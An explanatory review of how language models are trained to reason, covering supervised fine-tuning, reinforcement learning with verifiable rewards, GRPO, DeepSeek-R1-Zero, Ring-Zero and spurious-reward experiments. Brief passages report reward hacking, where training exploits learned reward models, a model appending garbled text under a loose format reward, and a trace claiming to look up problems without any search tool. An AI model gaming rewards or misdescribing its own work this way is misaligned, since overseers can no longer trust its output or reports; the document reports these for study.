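# Can language models learn to reason by reinforcement learning alone, and what do process reward models add?

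## How is a language model trained to reason?

A reasoning model is a large language model that works through a problem in writing before it gives an answer. Developers mainly make one by training a language model to reproduce worked solutions, or by letting it attempt problems and rewarding the attempts that end in a correct answer. Before 2025, they usually trained the model on worked solutions first and then used rewards to refine it. Since then, researchers have disputed whether rewards alone can teach a model to reason, whether they give it new abilities, and whether scoring every step of a solution is better than scoring only the result. A process reward model (PRM) is a separate model that scores each step.

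Raschka (2026), in *Building Reasoning Models from the Ground Up*, describes a reasoning model as a conventional language model given a further round of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. He writes that almost all current language models are reasoning models or offer a reasoning mode.

### Base models and reasoning traces

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. In pre-training, developers run it over trillions of tokens and repeatedly adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token more probable. The result is called a base model. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) note in their survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* that pre-training gives every token the same weight regardless of its quality, so a base model has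 no built-in preference for good answers over bad ones. It only continues the text it is given, so after an exam question it may produce a solution or another exam question.

The Chinese company DeepSeek pre-trained DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters, on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek then turned this base model into a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, without a training stage in which the model learned to copy worked solutions.

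A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the series of written steps that leads to an answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the effect of these steps with a question about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. When the prompt contained a sample question with only its final answer, the model answered 27. When the sample answer included its working, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and correctly answered 9. Eight such samples in the prompt more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT and PaLM models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, without any change to the models' parameters. The gain appeared only in models of around 100 billion parameters. Smaller models of that time wrote fluent steps that made no sense, and scored lower than they did without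 them.

Writing out intermediate steps helps a language model partly because its architecture, the transformer, passes each token through a fixed number of layers. A calculation with many dependent stages may not fit into one pass, but the model can write down an intermediate result and read it back on the next pass, using the written tokens as a kind of memory. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) formalizes this idea. It shows that written steps add little power if their number grows only with the logarithm of the problem's length, but add significant power on sequential problems if it grows in proportion to the length. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that a transformer of fixed depth, given T written steps, can solve any problem that a Boolean circuit with T gates can solve. These theorems concern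 what a transformer could compute with suitable parameters, not whether training would find those parameters.

Experiments support this. Wei and colleagues had models write a row of dots in place of the steps, which gave them extra tokens to compute with but no intermediate results to read, and accuracy stayed near the baseline. Accuracy was no better when the models wrote the reasoning after the answer. So the content of the steps seems to be what improves accuracy, and it has to come before the answer.

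### Copying solutions or rewarding answers

Prompting draws on whatever the model can already do. To change what it does by default, developers have to change its parameters.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reason with the same procedure as pre-training, but on different text. The training set consists of questions paired with complete reasoning traces, and each update makes the next token of the trace a little more probable. Every token counts equally, whether it is part of a key insight or filler. The method therefore depends on someone having written good solutions, and Wei and colleagues noted that a large set of high-quality traces is costly to create. *DeepSeek-R1* also argues that solutions written by people often leave out checking and reconsideration, and that a model trained to replicate these solutions can hardly surpass them.

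The traces may also come from another model. Distillation means training a student model on the outputs or token probabilities of a teacher model, which is usually stronger.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) needs no written solutions, only questions and an automatic way to check the results, such as a known answer or a set of unit tests for a program. The model writes its own attempts, called rollouts, a program checks them, and the update makes successful rollouts more probable and unsuccessful ones less so. DeepSeek's mathematics set held about 26,000 questions, and a rollout earned 1 if its final answer matched the reference and 0 if it did not. RLVR covers only problems whose answers a machine can check, so DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because a program cannot easily tell whether a proof is correct.

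The two methods are closer than they look. Wang and colleagues write both as one update rule, in which the change to the parameters is a sum over tokens:

change ∝ Σ (coefficient × gradient of the token's log-probability)

A token's gradient is the direction in which the parameters move to make that token more probable. Training multiplies this gradient by a coefficient. In supervised fine-tuning, the coefficient is always 1 and the tokens come from someone else's text. In RLVR, the model writes the tokens itself, and the coefficient depends on the reward and can be negative.

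| | Supervised fine-tuning on traces | RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| What goes in | Questions with full written solutions | Questions with checkable answers or unit tests |
| Who writes the text | People or another model | The model in training |
| What the update changes | The model's parameters | The model's parameters |
| Weight on each token | Always 1 | Positive or negative, depending on the reward |
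| Main expense | Obtaining good solutions | Generating many attempts |
| Where it stalls | When the model has outgrown its examples | When the model never reaches a correct answer |

The last row shows why supervised fine-tuning traditionally comes before reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what the model already writes now and then. A base model that rambles, or that never states its answer in a form the checker can read, gives the checker nothing to reward. After a round of supervised fine-tuning, some rollouts succeed, and reinforcement learning can improve the model from there. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which is typical of the period, introduces reinforcement learning as a means of "further improving" a model after supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning raised the model's accuracy from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of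 competition problems.

Many developers still use supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The flagship models of Alibaba's Qwen 3 series (2025) first went through a "cold start", a short round of supervised fine-tuning on long reasoning traces. Reinforcement learning then raised their score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 70.1 to 85.1. Such gains don't show what reinforcement learning would have achieved without the earlier stage.

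*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a method between copying and reward. The researchers started with GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, and a set of questions with known answers. Given a few worked examples in the prompt, the model wrote a trace and an answer for each question. The researchers discarded every trace that ended in a wrong answer, fine-tuned the original model on the rest, and used the improved model to write a new batch. They repeated this process until the scores stopped rising.

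Each round is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on solutions the model wrote itself, filtered to keep those with correct answers. Zelikman and colleagues show that the loop approximates a policy gradient, the standard form of reinforcement learning for language models, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A reward of 0 cancels a rollout's gradient, which has the same effect as deleting the rollout from the training set. On CommonsenseQA, a test with five options per question, accuracy rose from 36.6% with prompting alone to 68.8%, compared with 60.0% for the same model fine-tuned on answers without reasoning. On GSM8K, accuracy rose only from 3.1% to 10.1%.

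STaR also ran into two obstacles that persist in the field. First, the model learns nothing from problems it fails, so the loop halts once it stops solving new ones. Zelikman and colleagues partly solved this by showing the model the correct answer, asking for a trace that leads to it, and then training on the trace as if there had been no hint. This raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA to 72.5% but barely changed it on GSM8K. Second, the starting model must already be able to reason a little. The loop failed to start with GPT-2, an older and smaller model, even on addition.

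### One step of GRPO

Most of the experiments in the later dispute use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, or a variant of it. A raw reward of 1 means little by itself, because the question may have been easy, so both GRPO and the older standard method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), compare the reward with a baseline. PPO gets its baseline from a second network, the value model, which estimates from a partial solution how well it will turn out. The value model is typically about as large as the model being trained, and accurate estimates are hard to make, particularly when a long trace may reverse its earlier conclusions. GRPO drops the value model and compares each rollout's reward with the rewards of other attempts at the same question.

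One step runs as follows. The model writes a group of rollouts for a question; DeepSeek used 16 per question for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with 32 questions in each step. The checker gives rollout i a reward r_i. The algorithm then computes an advantage for each rollout, which measures how far it did better or worse than its group:

A_i = (r_i − mean) / std

Here "mean" and "std" are the average and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. The advantage is the coefficient for every token in that rollout, so a positive advantage makes the whole text more probable and a negative one makes it less probable. To prevent abrupt changes to the model, the algorithm stops pushing a token's probability further once it has changed by more than a set ratio, and it penalizes the model for diverging from a reference copy of itself.

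Suppose 2 of the 16 rollouts are correct, and that correctness is all the reward measures. The mean is 2/16 = 0.125. The standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875), or about 0.33. A correct rollout therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.125) / 0.33, about +2.65, and a wrong one has (0 − 0.125) / 0.33, about −0.38. The two rare successes get a strong push, and the fourteen failures share an equal total push in the other direction. (The standard deviation here divides by 16, as in Wang and colleagues; dividing by 15 would change the figures slightly.)

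The same arithmetic gives very different results for other groups:

| Correct rollouts out of 16 | Mean | Std | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none in group | 0 |
| 1 | 0.0625 | 0.24 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.33 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | 0.9375 | 0.24 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none in group |

When all 16 rollouts are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. (The formula gives 0/0, which in practice counts as 0.) The model therefore learns nothing about the problem from its 16 attempts. This is STaR's first obstacle in a new form, although GRPO does make use of the failures whenever one attempt succeeds. The model also learns nothing from a group of 16 correct rollouts, though this is less worrying. The training software for OLMo 3, an open model from 2025, discarded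 all groups with identical rewards and drew others in their place.

They also stopped dividing by the standard deviation. When only one of 16 rollouts succeeds, its reward is 0.94 above the group's mean, compared with 0.5 for each success when eight succeed. Dividing by the standard deviation widens that gap to 3.87 against 1.00. The division therefore amplifies the advantages on questions that are nearly too hard or nearly too easy, and it is not obvious that those questions should get extra weight.

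DeepSeek's actual reward also had a component for putting the reasoning and the answer between the right markers. The model could therefore still learn something about layout from a group of 16 wrong answers, but nothing about mathematics.

### Scoring the answer or scoring the steps

Everything so far has used an outcome reward, one that depends only on the final result. A process reward goes to the intermediate steps of a solution. The apple question shows the difference, if a model makes a slip in the middle:

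| Step | Outcome reward | Process reward |
|---|---|---|
| The cafeteria had 23 apples and used 20. | | 1 |
| 23 − 20 = 13. | | 0 |
| 13 + 6 = 19, so the answer is 19. | 0 | 0 or 1 |

The correct answer is 9, so the outcome reward is 0. If other rollouts in the group did better, GRPO makes all three lines less probable, including the first, which is correct. A process reward penalizes the subtraction specifically. Working out which steps caused a success or a failure is called credit assignment. Outcome rewards rely on averaging for this, since over many rollouts sound steps should appear more often in correct solutions than in wrong ones. Process rewards have difficulties of their own. In the third line, the addition is right but starts from a wrong number, so whoever builds the scorer has to decide whether to reward it.

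Now suppose that a second slip had brought the total back to 9. The outcome reward would be 1, and training would reinforce both mistakes. Wei and colleagues checked 50 correct answers from one model by hand and found that the model had reached 2 of them through faulty reasoning and luck. That share is small, but 50 answers is a small sample, and the model had not yet been trained with outcome rewards.

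DeepSeek has taken different positions on whether to reward each step of a model's reasoning. In 2024, *DeepSeekMath* argued that a single reward at the end may not be enough to supervise complex mathematics, and proposed a version of GRPO with a reward after each step. A year later, the company trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero without any learned reward model, for steps or for answers, saying that large-scale training tends to exploit such models. This is known as reward hacking, where the reward goes up but the work doesn't improve.

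### Three questions that are easy to confuse

The claim that language models "learn to reason by reinforcement learning" can mean several things, and people often treat evidence for one as evidence for another.

Researchers test whether answer-only training works by applying RLVR directly to a base model, without supervised fine-tuning first. This set-up is called zero RL. They then check whether the model solves more problems, usually by measuring its accuracy on a single attempt.

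Whether such training creates new ability is harder to establish and requires a different measure, pass@k, which is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled attempts is correct. Suppose a base model solves a problem in 2 of 16 attempts, and after training it succeeds in 15 of 16. Its success rate on a single attempt has risen from 12.5% to about 94%, a large practical gain, but the problem already counted as solved at k = 16, so training has made an existing ability reliable. Evidence of new ability has to come from problems that the base model fails no matter how many attempts are sampled. On those problems, every attempt in a GRPO group is wrong, so the group gives no training signal. Any progress on them has to carry over from other problems, where some attempts did succeed. This is possible, but experiments are needed to show whether it happens.

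Finding out whether scoring the steps works better than scoring only the answer requires comparing the two rewards directly, ideally on the same model and the same problems. The answers to the other questions don't settle it. Answer-only training might work well but waste most of its rollouts, in which case step scores could reach the same accuracy with less computation. Or it might still do better despite the waste, because training against a step scorer produces text that the scorer overrates. A process reward model (PRM) can also be useful without reinforcement learning. In best-of-N selection, a model writes N solutions and a scorer picks the one to keep, so a PRM may be good at choosing among finished solutions but poor at training the model that writes them.

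## Can a base model learn to reason from answer checks alone?

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the best-known test of zero RL. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, according to the current version of *DeepSeek-R1*. (The first version, from January 2025, reported 71.0%.) A rise that large shows that answer checks alone can be enough. It doesn't show that they are enough for every base model, or that the longer traces that came with it contain better reasoning.

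### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

DeepSeek put every question into the same short template. The template describes a conversation in which an assistant thinks a problem through before answering, and it specifies the markers that go around the reasoning and the answer. It contains no worked examples or advice on solving problems, because DeepSeek wanted to observe what the model would do without hints.

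DeepSeek gave equal weight to the rewards for a correct answer and for the right layout. Besides mathematics questions, its reasoning data included 17,000 programming problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles.

Training ran for 10,400 steps of 512 rollouts each, or about 5.3 million attempts. It used 512 GPUs for roughly 198 hours, which *DeepSeek-R1* prices at $202,000, not counting the cost of pre-training the base model. DeepSeek limited rollouts to 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 steps, then doubled the limit to 65,536. Accuracy and rollout length both jumped after the change, so part of the final score seems to come from allowing longer rollouts.

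The 77.9% is the average accuracy of a single attempt. When DeepSeek sampled several answers to each question and took the most common one, accuracy rose to 86.7%. During training, accuracy improved most on harder problems. On MATH, which has five difficulty levels, accuracy on the easiest three soon reached 90–95% and stayed there, while accuracy on level 5 climbed from about 55% to 90%.

The traces grew longer throughout training, although the reward had no term for length. The model also began to check its work and change its approach more often. In a well-known example from DeepSeek, an intermediate version of the model was solving an equation with nested square roots when it wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here", and started over. DeepSeek presented this "aha moment" as evidence that a model with the right incentives will develop advanced strategies without being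 taught them.

The evidence for a sudden change is weaker than the example suggests. DeepSeek counted ten words associated with second thoughts, such as "mistake" and "verify", and found that the count rose five- to sevenfold during training. Some of that increase may reflect longer traces. The word "wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000, around the time DeepSeek doubled the output limit. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran DeepSeek-V3-Base on 500 MATH questions and found that it already expressed second thoughts before any reinforcement learning. R1-Zero did so more often, but the responses that contained second thoughts were not necessarily more accurate.

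### What the later stages changed

Training on answer checks made R1-Zero much better at mathematics, but the model was hard to use. Its reasoning traces were difficult to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, and it did poorly at writing and open-ended questions. The training also made it worse at following instructions. On IF-Eval, which tests whether a model follows instructions about format, it scored 46.6, compared with 58.6 for the base model.

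DeepSeek therefore built a second model, DeepSeek-R1, from the same base model. In a first step called the cold start, DeepSeek trained it to imitate thousands of long reasoning traces, most of them written by R1-Zero, which had learned to reason through reinforcement learning. DeepSeek kept traces that were readable and ended in a correct answer, and had its chat model DeepSeek-V3 rewrite them in a more natural style. Human annotators wrote sample revisions and checked the results.

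Next came reinforcement learning with answer checks and an extra reward for keeping to one language. DeepSeek used the resulting model to write about 600,000 correct traces, added 200,000 examples of other work such as writing and translation, and fine-tuned the base model afresh on the whole set. The last stage was another round of reinforcement learning, which combined answer checks with learned reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. *DeepSeek-R1* gives scores for the intermediate models, which it calls Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3:

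| Model | Latest stage of training | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) | IF-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning on the base model | 77.9 | 75.8 | 50.0 | 46.6 |
| Dev1 | Cold start | 59.0 | 66.1 | 57.5 | 71.7 |
| Dev2 | Reinforcement learning | 74.0 | 70.7 | 63.5 | 72.0 |
| Dev3 | Fine-tuning on 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 71.2 | 64.6 | 78.1 |
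| R1 | Reinforcement learning | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 | 83.3 |

After the cold start, the model scored almost 19 points lower on AIME than R1-Zero. DeepSeek attributes this to the small size of the cold-start dataset. Reinforcement learning recovered 15 of those points, and the finished model, R1, was 1.9 points ahead of R1-Zero, or about half a problem on a 30-problem test. It stayed below R1-Zero on GPQA Diamond. On CNMO 2024, a Chinese mathematics competition, R1 scored 78.8, compared with 88.1 for R1-Zero.

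The cold start did much more for the way the model responded. The IF-Eval score after the cold start was 25 points above R1-Zero's, and DeepSeek describes its motivation as "primarily product-driven". Programming is a less clear case, since LiveCodeBench scores rose at every stage. A program has to meet its specification exactly, so better instruction-following may explain some of that rise, but we can't distinguish its effect from that of better reasoning about code from the scores alone.

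These results show that a cold start was not necessary for this level of mathematics. Whether it would help or hurt with everything else equal remains open, because R1 also differed from R1-Zero in its data and rewards, and its first round of reinforcement learning had a lower output limit.

### Results from other base models

DeepSeek-V3-Base is a very large model, and DeepSeek's early attempts with smaller ones failed. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that neither a dense model with 7 billion parameters nor a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion (one that uses only some of its parameters for each token) made meaningful progress on AIME. As their responses got longer, the models tended to repeat themselves.

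DeepSeek had more success with Qwen2.5-32B, a base model from Alibaba. After zero RL, the model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024, 91.6% on MATH-500 (a 500-problem selection from MATH) and 55.0% on GPQA Diamond. Other groups used the same base model and tried to beat these scores. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) reports higher scores on all three tests with a tenth of the training steps. It used a deliberately simple recipe of standard PPO instead of GRPO, a rule-based reward, and no penalty for diverging from a reference model. So zero RL doesn't require GRPO or that penalty.

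In *DAPO*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) initially reached only 30% on AIME 2024 using GRPO on Qwen2.5-32B, then raised this to 50% by changing the algorithm. They replaced groups with identical rewards, as the training software for OLMo 3 did. They also loosened the limit on how far an update can raise a token's probability, so that unusual steps that work could become likely faster. If the limit were 20%, for example, an update could raise a token's probability from 50% to 60%, but from 1% to only 1.2%.

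A 20-point difference on the same base model suggests that when a model fails to improve under zero RL, the training set-up may be the cause. This could also be true of DeepSeek's early failures.

Small models can improve with answer checks alone. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the harder MATH questions for 27 hours on eight GPUs, and its score on AIME 2024 rose from 16.7% to 43.3% with the same prompt template. DeepSeek later got zero RL to work on another small model, Qwen2-Math-7B. But both models were already specialized in mathematics, and Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen2.5-Math had seen questions joined to their answers in pre-training. If so, it had already had something like supervised fine-tuning.

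*SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) tested zero RL, which is reinforcement learning applied directly to a base model, on ten models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. These included Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek models as well as the Qwen2.5 series. The researchers considered Qwen2.5 unrepresentative because its base models already followed instructions and reflected on their work. The models developed differently during training, and longer responses did not always come with behaviors such as verification. The researchers also saw an "aha moment" in small models from outside the Qwen family, which is some evidence that the effects of zero RL are not peculiar to Qwen.

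*Magistral* (2025), from the French company Mistral, describes reinforcement learning on Mistral Medium 3 without any traces from another reasoning model. This raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 26.8% to 73.6%. It is not strictly zero RL, because Mistral Medium 3 had already learned to follow instructions. In a separate experiment, Mistral first fine-tuned the model on about 1.3 million responses written by DeepSeek-R1, then applied reinforcement learning on its hardest problems. Even after this extensive imitation of a strong model, reinforcement learning from answer checks added more than 10 points on AIME 2025 and 5 on LiveCodeBench.

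### Why longer traces are weak evidence

The original GRPO divides each rollout's contribution to the update by the rollout's length in tokens. Liu and colleagues show that this favors long wrong answers.

In the earlier example with 2 correct rollouts out of 16, the advantages were about −0.38 and +2.65. Dividing them by length gives:

| Rollout | Length in tokens | Push on each token |
|---|---|---|
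| Wrong | 1,000 | −0.00038 |
| Wrong | 4,000 | −0.000095 |
| Correct | 1,000 | +0.00265 |
| Correct | 4,000 | +0.00066 |

Each token in the long wrong answer receives a quarter of the penalty given to a token in the short one. Over many updates, this makes the model's wrong answers longer. Correct answers tend to get shorter, because the short ones are reinforced more strongly per token. According to *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025), GRPO would therefore tend to shorten responses if it learned only from successes, and to lengthen them if it learned only from failures.

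If the algorithm itself lengthens wrong answers, the growth of R1-Zero's traces isn't enough to show deeper reasoning, though many people had read it that way. It's less clear how much of that growth the bias explains. The GRPO formula printed in *DeepSeek-R1* treats each rollout as a whole and has no visible division by length, and Liu and colleagues say only that the bias may have contributed. They also found division by length in several popular open-source versions of PPO, even though the PPO formula doesn't call for it.

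Their remedy, Dr. GRPO, removes both the division by length and the division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In their experiments, wrong answers stopped getting steadily longer and accuracy did not drop. DAPO makes a related change, described in *λ-GRPO* (2025), by giving equal weight to every token in every response instead of splitting one reward among the tokens of a long response.

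A later experiment seems to suggest the opposite. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 104 billion parameters and compared the two ways of weighting tokens. Responses grew longer with a plain sum over tokens but stayed about the same length when the sum was divided by response length.

The findings can in principle be reconciled. Without the division by length, a longer rollout has a larger total effect on the training update, which makes correct rollouts more likely and wrong ones less likely. Responses should therefore get longer where long attempts succeed more often than short ones, and shorter where long attempts mostly fail. Differences in the base models and training set-ups may also explain the findings. Under either explanation, the weighting of tokens can change the length of a trace without changing the quality of the reasoning.

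Tang and colleagues give more direct evidence of wasted length. They found that responses to easy questions, which the model already answered correctly at the first attempt, kept growing as training went on, and they call this "length inertia". In another comparison, raising the output limit from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens nearly doubled the average response length but barely raised the reward. In one run, the format reward didn't require the model to stop after its answer, and the model began to append endless garbled text. Requiring the response to end at the closing marker fixed this.

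### Zero RL with a trillion parameters

In its main experiment, *Ring-Zero*, published in July 2026, applied zero RL to Ling-2.5-1T-Base, which has one trillion parameters and uses 63 billion of them for each token. After 3,600 steps, the model reached 89.1% on AIME 2024 and 83.3% on AIME 2025. The 104-billion-parameter model, trained the same way, had reached 71.7% and 63.5% after 5,200 steps.

Tang and colleagues conclude that massive size is a "fundamental prerequisite" for effective zero RL. Their comparison of two models is weak evidence for that, and the results from 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter models contradict it if "effective" means any substantial improvement. The comparison does support the more modest claim that a larger base model learns in fewer steps and reaches higher performance.

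Only this first stage is zero RL in the strict sense. Tang and colleagues next collected the trained model's solutions, chose the shortest correct one for each question, removed passages that the model marked as redundant, and fine-tuned the original base model on the result. This resembles STaR, but the solutions came from a model trained with reinforcement learning. They then ran a second round of reinforcement learning. Accuracy on AIME 2026 rose from 84.2% after the first stage to 88.1% after fine-tuning and 92.5% after the second round.

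No person or stronger model wrote solutions for any of these stages. But as the problems became harder, rules could no longer match the answers reliably, so Tang and colleagues had another language model compare each answer with the reference.

They describe the result as competitive with frontier models. That is fair on AIME 2026, where the eight models in their comparison scored between 89.8% and 98.3%. On IMOAnswerBench, a harder test, their model scored 72.7% after the second round, behind seven of the eight. GPT-5.5 led with 91.4%.

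Tang and colleagues also stress how few modifications they needed, but in tests on the 104-billion-parameter model, training was fragile without them. When they removed the penalty for diverging from a reference model, the reward eventually collapsed, although *Open-Reasoner-Zero* had succeeded without it. Rounding also caused the program that generated the rollouts and the one that computed the updates to assign slightly different probabilities to the same tokens. Training collapsed within about 800 steps when these differences were left uncorrected.

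The choice of algorithm involved a similar trade-off. DAPO and CISPO (which Tang and colleagues adopted) strengthen the training signal from improbable tokens. Both reduced the number of groups with no correct rollout faster than GRPO did, but were less stable.

Because length is a poor measure of a reasoning trace's quality, Tang and colleagues proposed three others. One is comprehensibility, or how easily a reader can follow the trace. They had a language model compare traces for 90 AIME problems, and it preferred their model's traces to those of four other models. A language model's preferences are suggestive, but they can't establish the researchers' further claim that human readers find the traces easier to follow.

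To measure reproducibility, they tested how much a weaker model learns from the traces. Qwen2.5-32B scored 78.4 after fine-tuning on 100,000 samples, compared with 72.6 for the version DeepSeek trained on 800,000 samples from R1. For a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, the scores were 74.5 and 70.0. Clearer traces may explain the higher scores, but the new teacher was also much better at mathematics than R1, and about a fifth of DeepSeek's samples had nothing to do with reasoning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of trace quality.

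The third measure, efficiency, is the average length of a correct trace. On AIME problems that all five models solved, Tang and colleagues' model used 6,368 tokens on average, less than half as many as any other model. Reinforcement learning alone did not produce such short traces. Tang and colleagues describe the traces from the first stage as excessively long and repetitive, and they shortened them by selecting short solutions and then dividing by length in the second round. A third round trained the model to work within different output limits. With a limit of 4,000 tokens, it scored 82.3% on AIME 2024, above R1-Zero's 77.9%, and used 2,353 tokens on average. A model that has learned from long traces therefore doesn't always need to write them.

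Some of the behaviors that Tang and colleagues highlight also look less impressive when examined closely. They report that the trillion-parameter model began to number its steps, try alternative methods and verify its results without specific rewards for these behaviors, whereas the smaller model had needed a hand-designed reward. Their evidence includes selected traces, and in one example of verification the model writes that it is "looking up similar problems", although the set-up they describe includes no search tool, so a passage that reads like a check isn't always one. They also found that the model would abandon a calculation and guess when it neared what it treated as its output limit, which makes sense under a reward that gives nothing for an unfinished answer.

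Tang and colleagues tracked pass@k with k = 1,024 during reinforcement learning. It rose early in training and then levelled off, while accuracy on a single attempt kept climbing. They call the early period "discovery", in which the model starts to solve problems it couldn't solve before, and the later one "sharpening", in which it becomes more reliable on problems it can already solve.

The word "discovery" may be too strong. An early rise in pass@1024 could come from new methods, or from a base model learning to finish its answers in a form the checker accepts. Tang and colleagues say the newly solved problems draw on abilities that were "dormant" after pre-training. They add that if the pre-training data lacked a concept or a proof technique, reinforcement learning could not invent it.

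## How much of the reasoning was already in the base model?

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without supervised reasoning traces, but *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that the base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, had already seen "a significant volume of reasoning trace data" because its pre-training data was rich in mathematics and code. DeepSeek says this exposure enables the base model to write plausible candidate solutions, which reinforcement learning can then sort and strengthen.

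Other language models wrote some of the base model's pre-training text. DeepSeek used only ordinary web pages and e-books and says it didn't deliberately add synthetic data, but some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have learned from those models indirectly. "No supervised traces" therefore accurately describes R1-Zero's post-training (everything after pre-training), but not all the data the model was trained on.

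It's harder to say how much this exposure mattered. Repeating pre-training without such text would be very expensive, so most of the evidence is indirect.

### An older base model

DeepSeek controlled for reasoning traces in the training data by running zero RL on Qwen2-Math-7B. Alibaba released that model in August 2024, a month before OpenAI launched o1, which DeepSeek describes as the first reasoning model. Qwen2-Math-7B's training data therefore can't include traces from models of that kind. After about 10,000 steps of zero RL, the model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024 and 18.1% on AIME 2025, compared with 7.9% and 4.6% for Alibaba's instruction-tuned version. The 2025 result is more convincing because the questions didn't exist when Alibaba trained the base model.

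So a model can learn to reason much better from answer checks without first reading the output of reasoning models. But the base model's release date rules out only that output from its training data. By 2024, the web already had plenty of worked solutions by people and step-by-step answers from ordinary chat models. DeepSeek also compares the trained model with the instruction-tuned version of the same base model, not with the base model before reinforcement learning, so the gap between the scores doesn't isolate what reinforcement learning added.

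The result also fits poorly with DeepSeek's report that its early attempts with a 7-billion-parameter model failed. DeepSeek concludes from those failures that zero RL depends heavily on the base model's capacity. If capacity means size, Qwen2-Math-7B is a counterexample.

A likelier explanation is that the two models differed in coverage, the probability that a model gives to correct solutions before further training. Qwen2-Math specializes in mathematics. With 16 rollouts per question, even a modest head start changes how often the model has something to learn from:

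| Chance that one rollout is correct | Chance of at least one correct rollout in 16 |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 10% | 81% |

A model in the first row would get no useful signal about correctness from most of its training. DeepSeek says only that the failed model was dense and had 7 billion parameters, so this explanation is hard to check. The training set-up may also have improved between the two experiments, and similar changes raised Yu and colleagues' score by 20 points.

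### Habits from pre-training

A base model can also have useful habits before reinforcement learning begins. Liu and colleagues had already found that DeepSeek-V3-Base's responses included second thoughts before any such training. Gandhi and colleagues (2025) identified four habits that help a model improve: verification, backtracking, setting subgoals, and backward chaining (working back from the goal).

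*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) summarizes their results: models that initially lacked these behaviors improved less under the same reinforcement learning, but further pre-training on text rich in the behaviors could make a model that had stopped improving improve well. This is stronger evidence than a correlation between behaviors and scores, because the researchers changed the behaviors and then observed the effect of reinforcement learning. It doesn't show where other base models got these behaviors, or whether a longer run of reinforcement learning could have produced them from scratch.

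In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao and colleagues (2025) controlled the mixture of pre-training data, which nobody can do with a finished commercial model. According to Qu, they found that reinforcement learning tended to concentrate the model's responses on patterns already established in pre-training. This held across several algorithms and model sizes, and changing the mixture changed which behaviors reinforcement learning amplified.

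This is good evidence that the same reward can have different effects on different base models. But a model could favor familiar patterns and still combine them in unfamiliar ways, so the evidence doesn't show that reinforcement learning can only teach a model to repeat what it has read.

### Rewards that ignore the right answer

If reinforcement learning mainly brings out abilities a model already has, even a bad reward might be enough to bring them out. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Spurious Rewards* using Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training. They trained it with GRPO for 300 steps on questions from a single dataset, changing the rule for awarding the reward in each run.

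| Reward | What earned a 1 | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | The reference answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | The untrained model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| Incorrect answer | A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Random | Chance, with a probability of 50% | 21.4 |
| Format | Any answer in a box, right or wrong | 13.8 |

Training with random rewards produced almost three-quarters of the gain that correct rewards did. To test incorrect rewards, the researchers used only questions where the model's most common answer was wrong, and rewarded that answer. They suggest rewarding wrong answers could help because many of them come from largely correct reasoning, and because the model still has to produce an answer the checker can read.

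Llama and OLMo models, by contrast, gained little from the random and incorrect rewards, or got worse. The two OLMo models improved significantly only when Shao and colleagues rewarded correct answers.

Much of the difference comes from Qwen2.5-Math-7B's tendency to write Python code when solving math problems. Before any reinforcement learning, it did so in 65% of its MATH-500 solutions, although it couldn't run the code and only predicted its output. Solutions with code were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28% for solutions in ordinary language. (One table in the paper gives 35% for the latter, but 28% fits the overall score.) Under the weak and spurious rewards, the share of solutions with code rose to about 90% or more. On average across the rewards, questions on which the model switched from ordinary language to code accounted for 58% of the gain.

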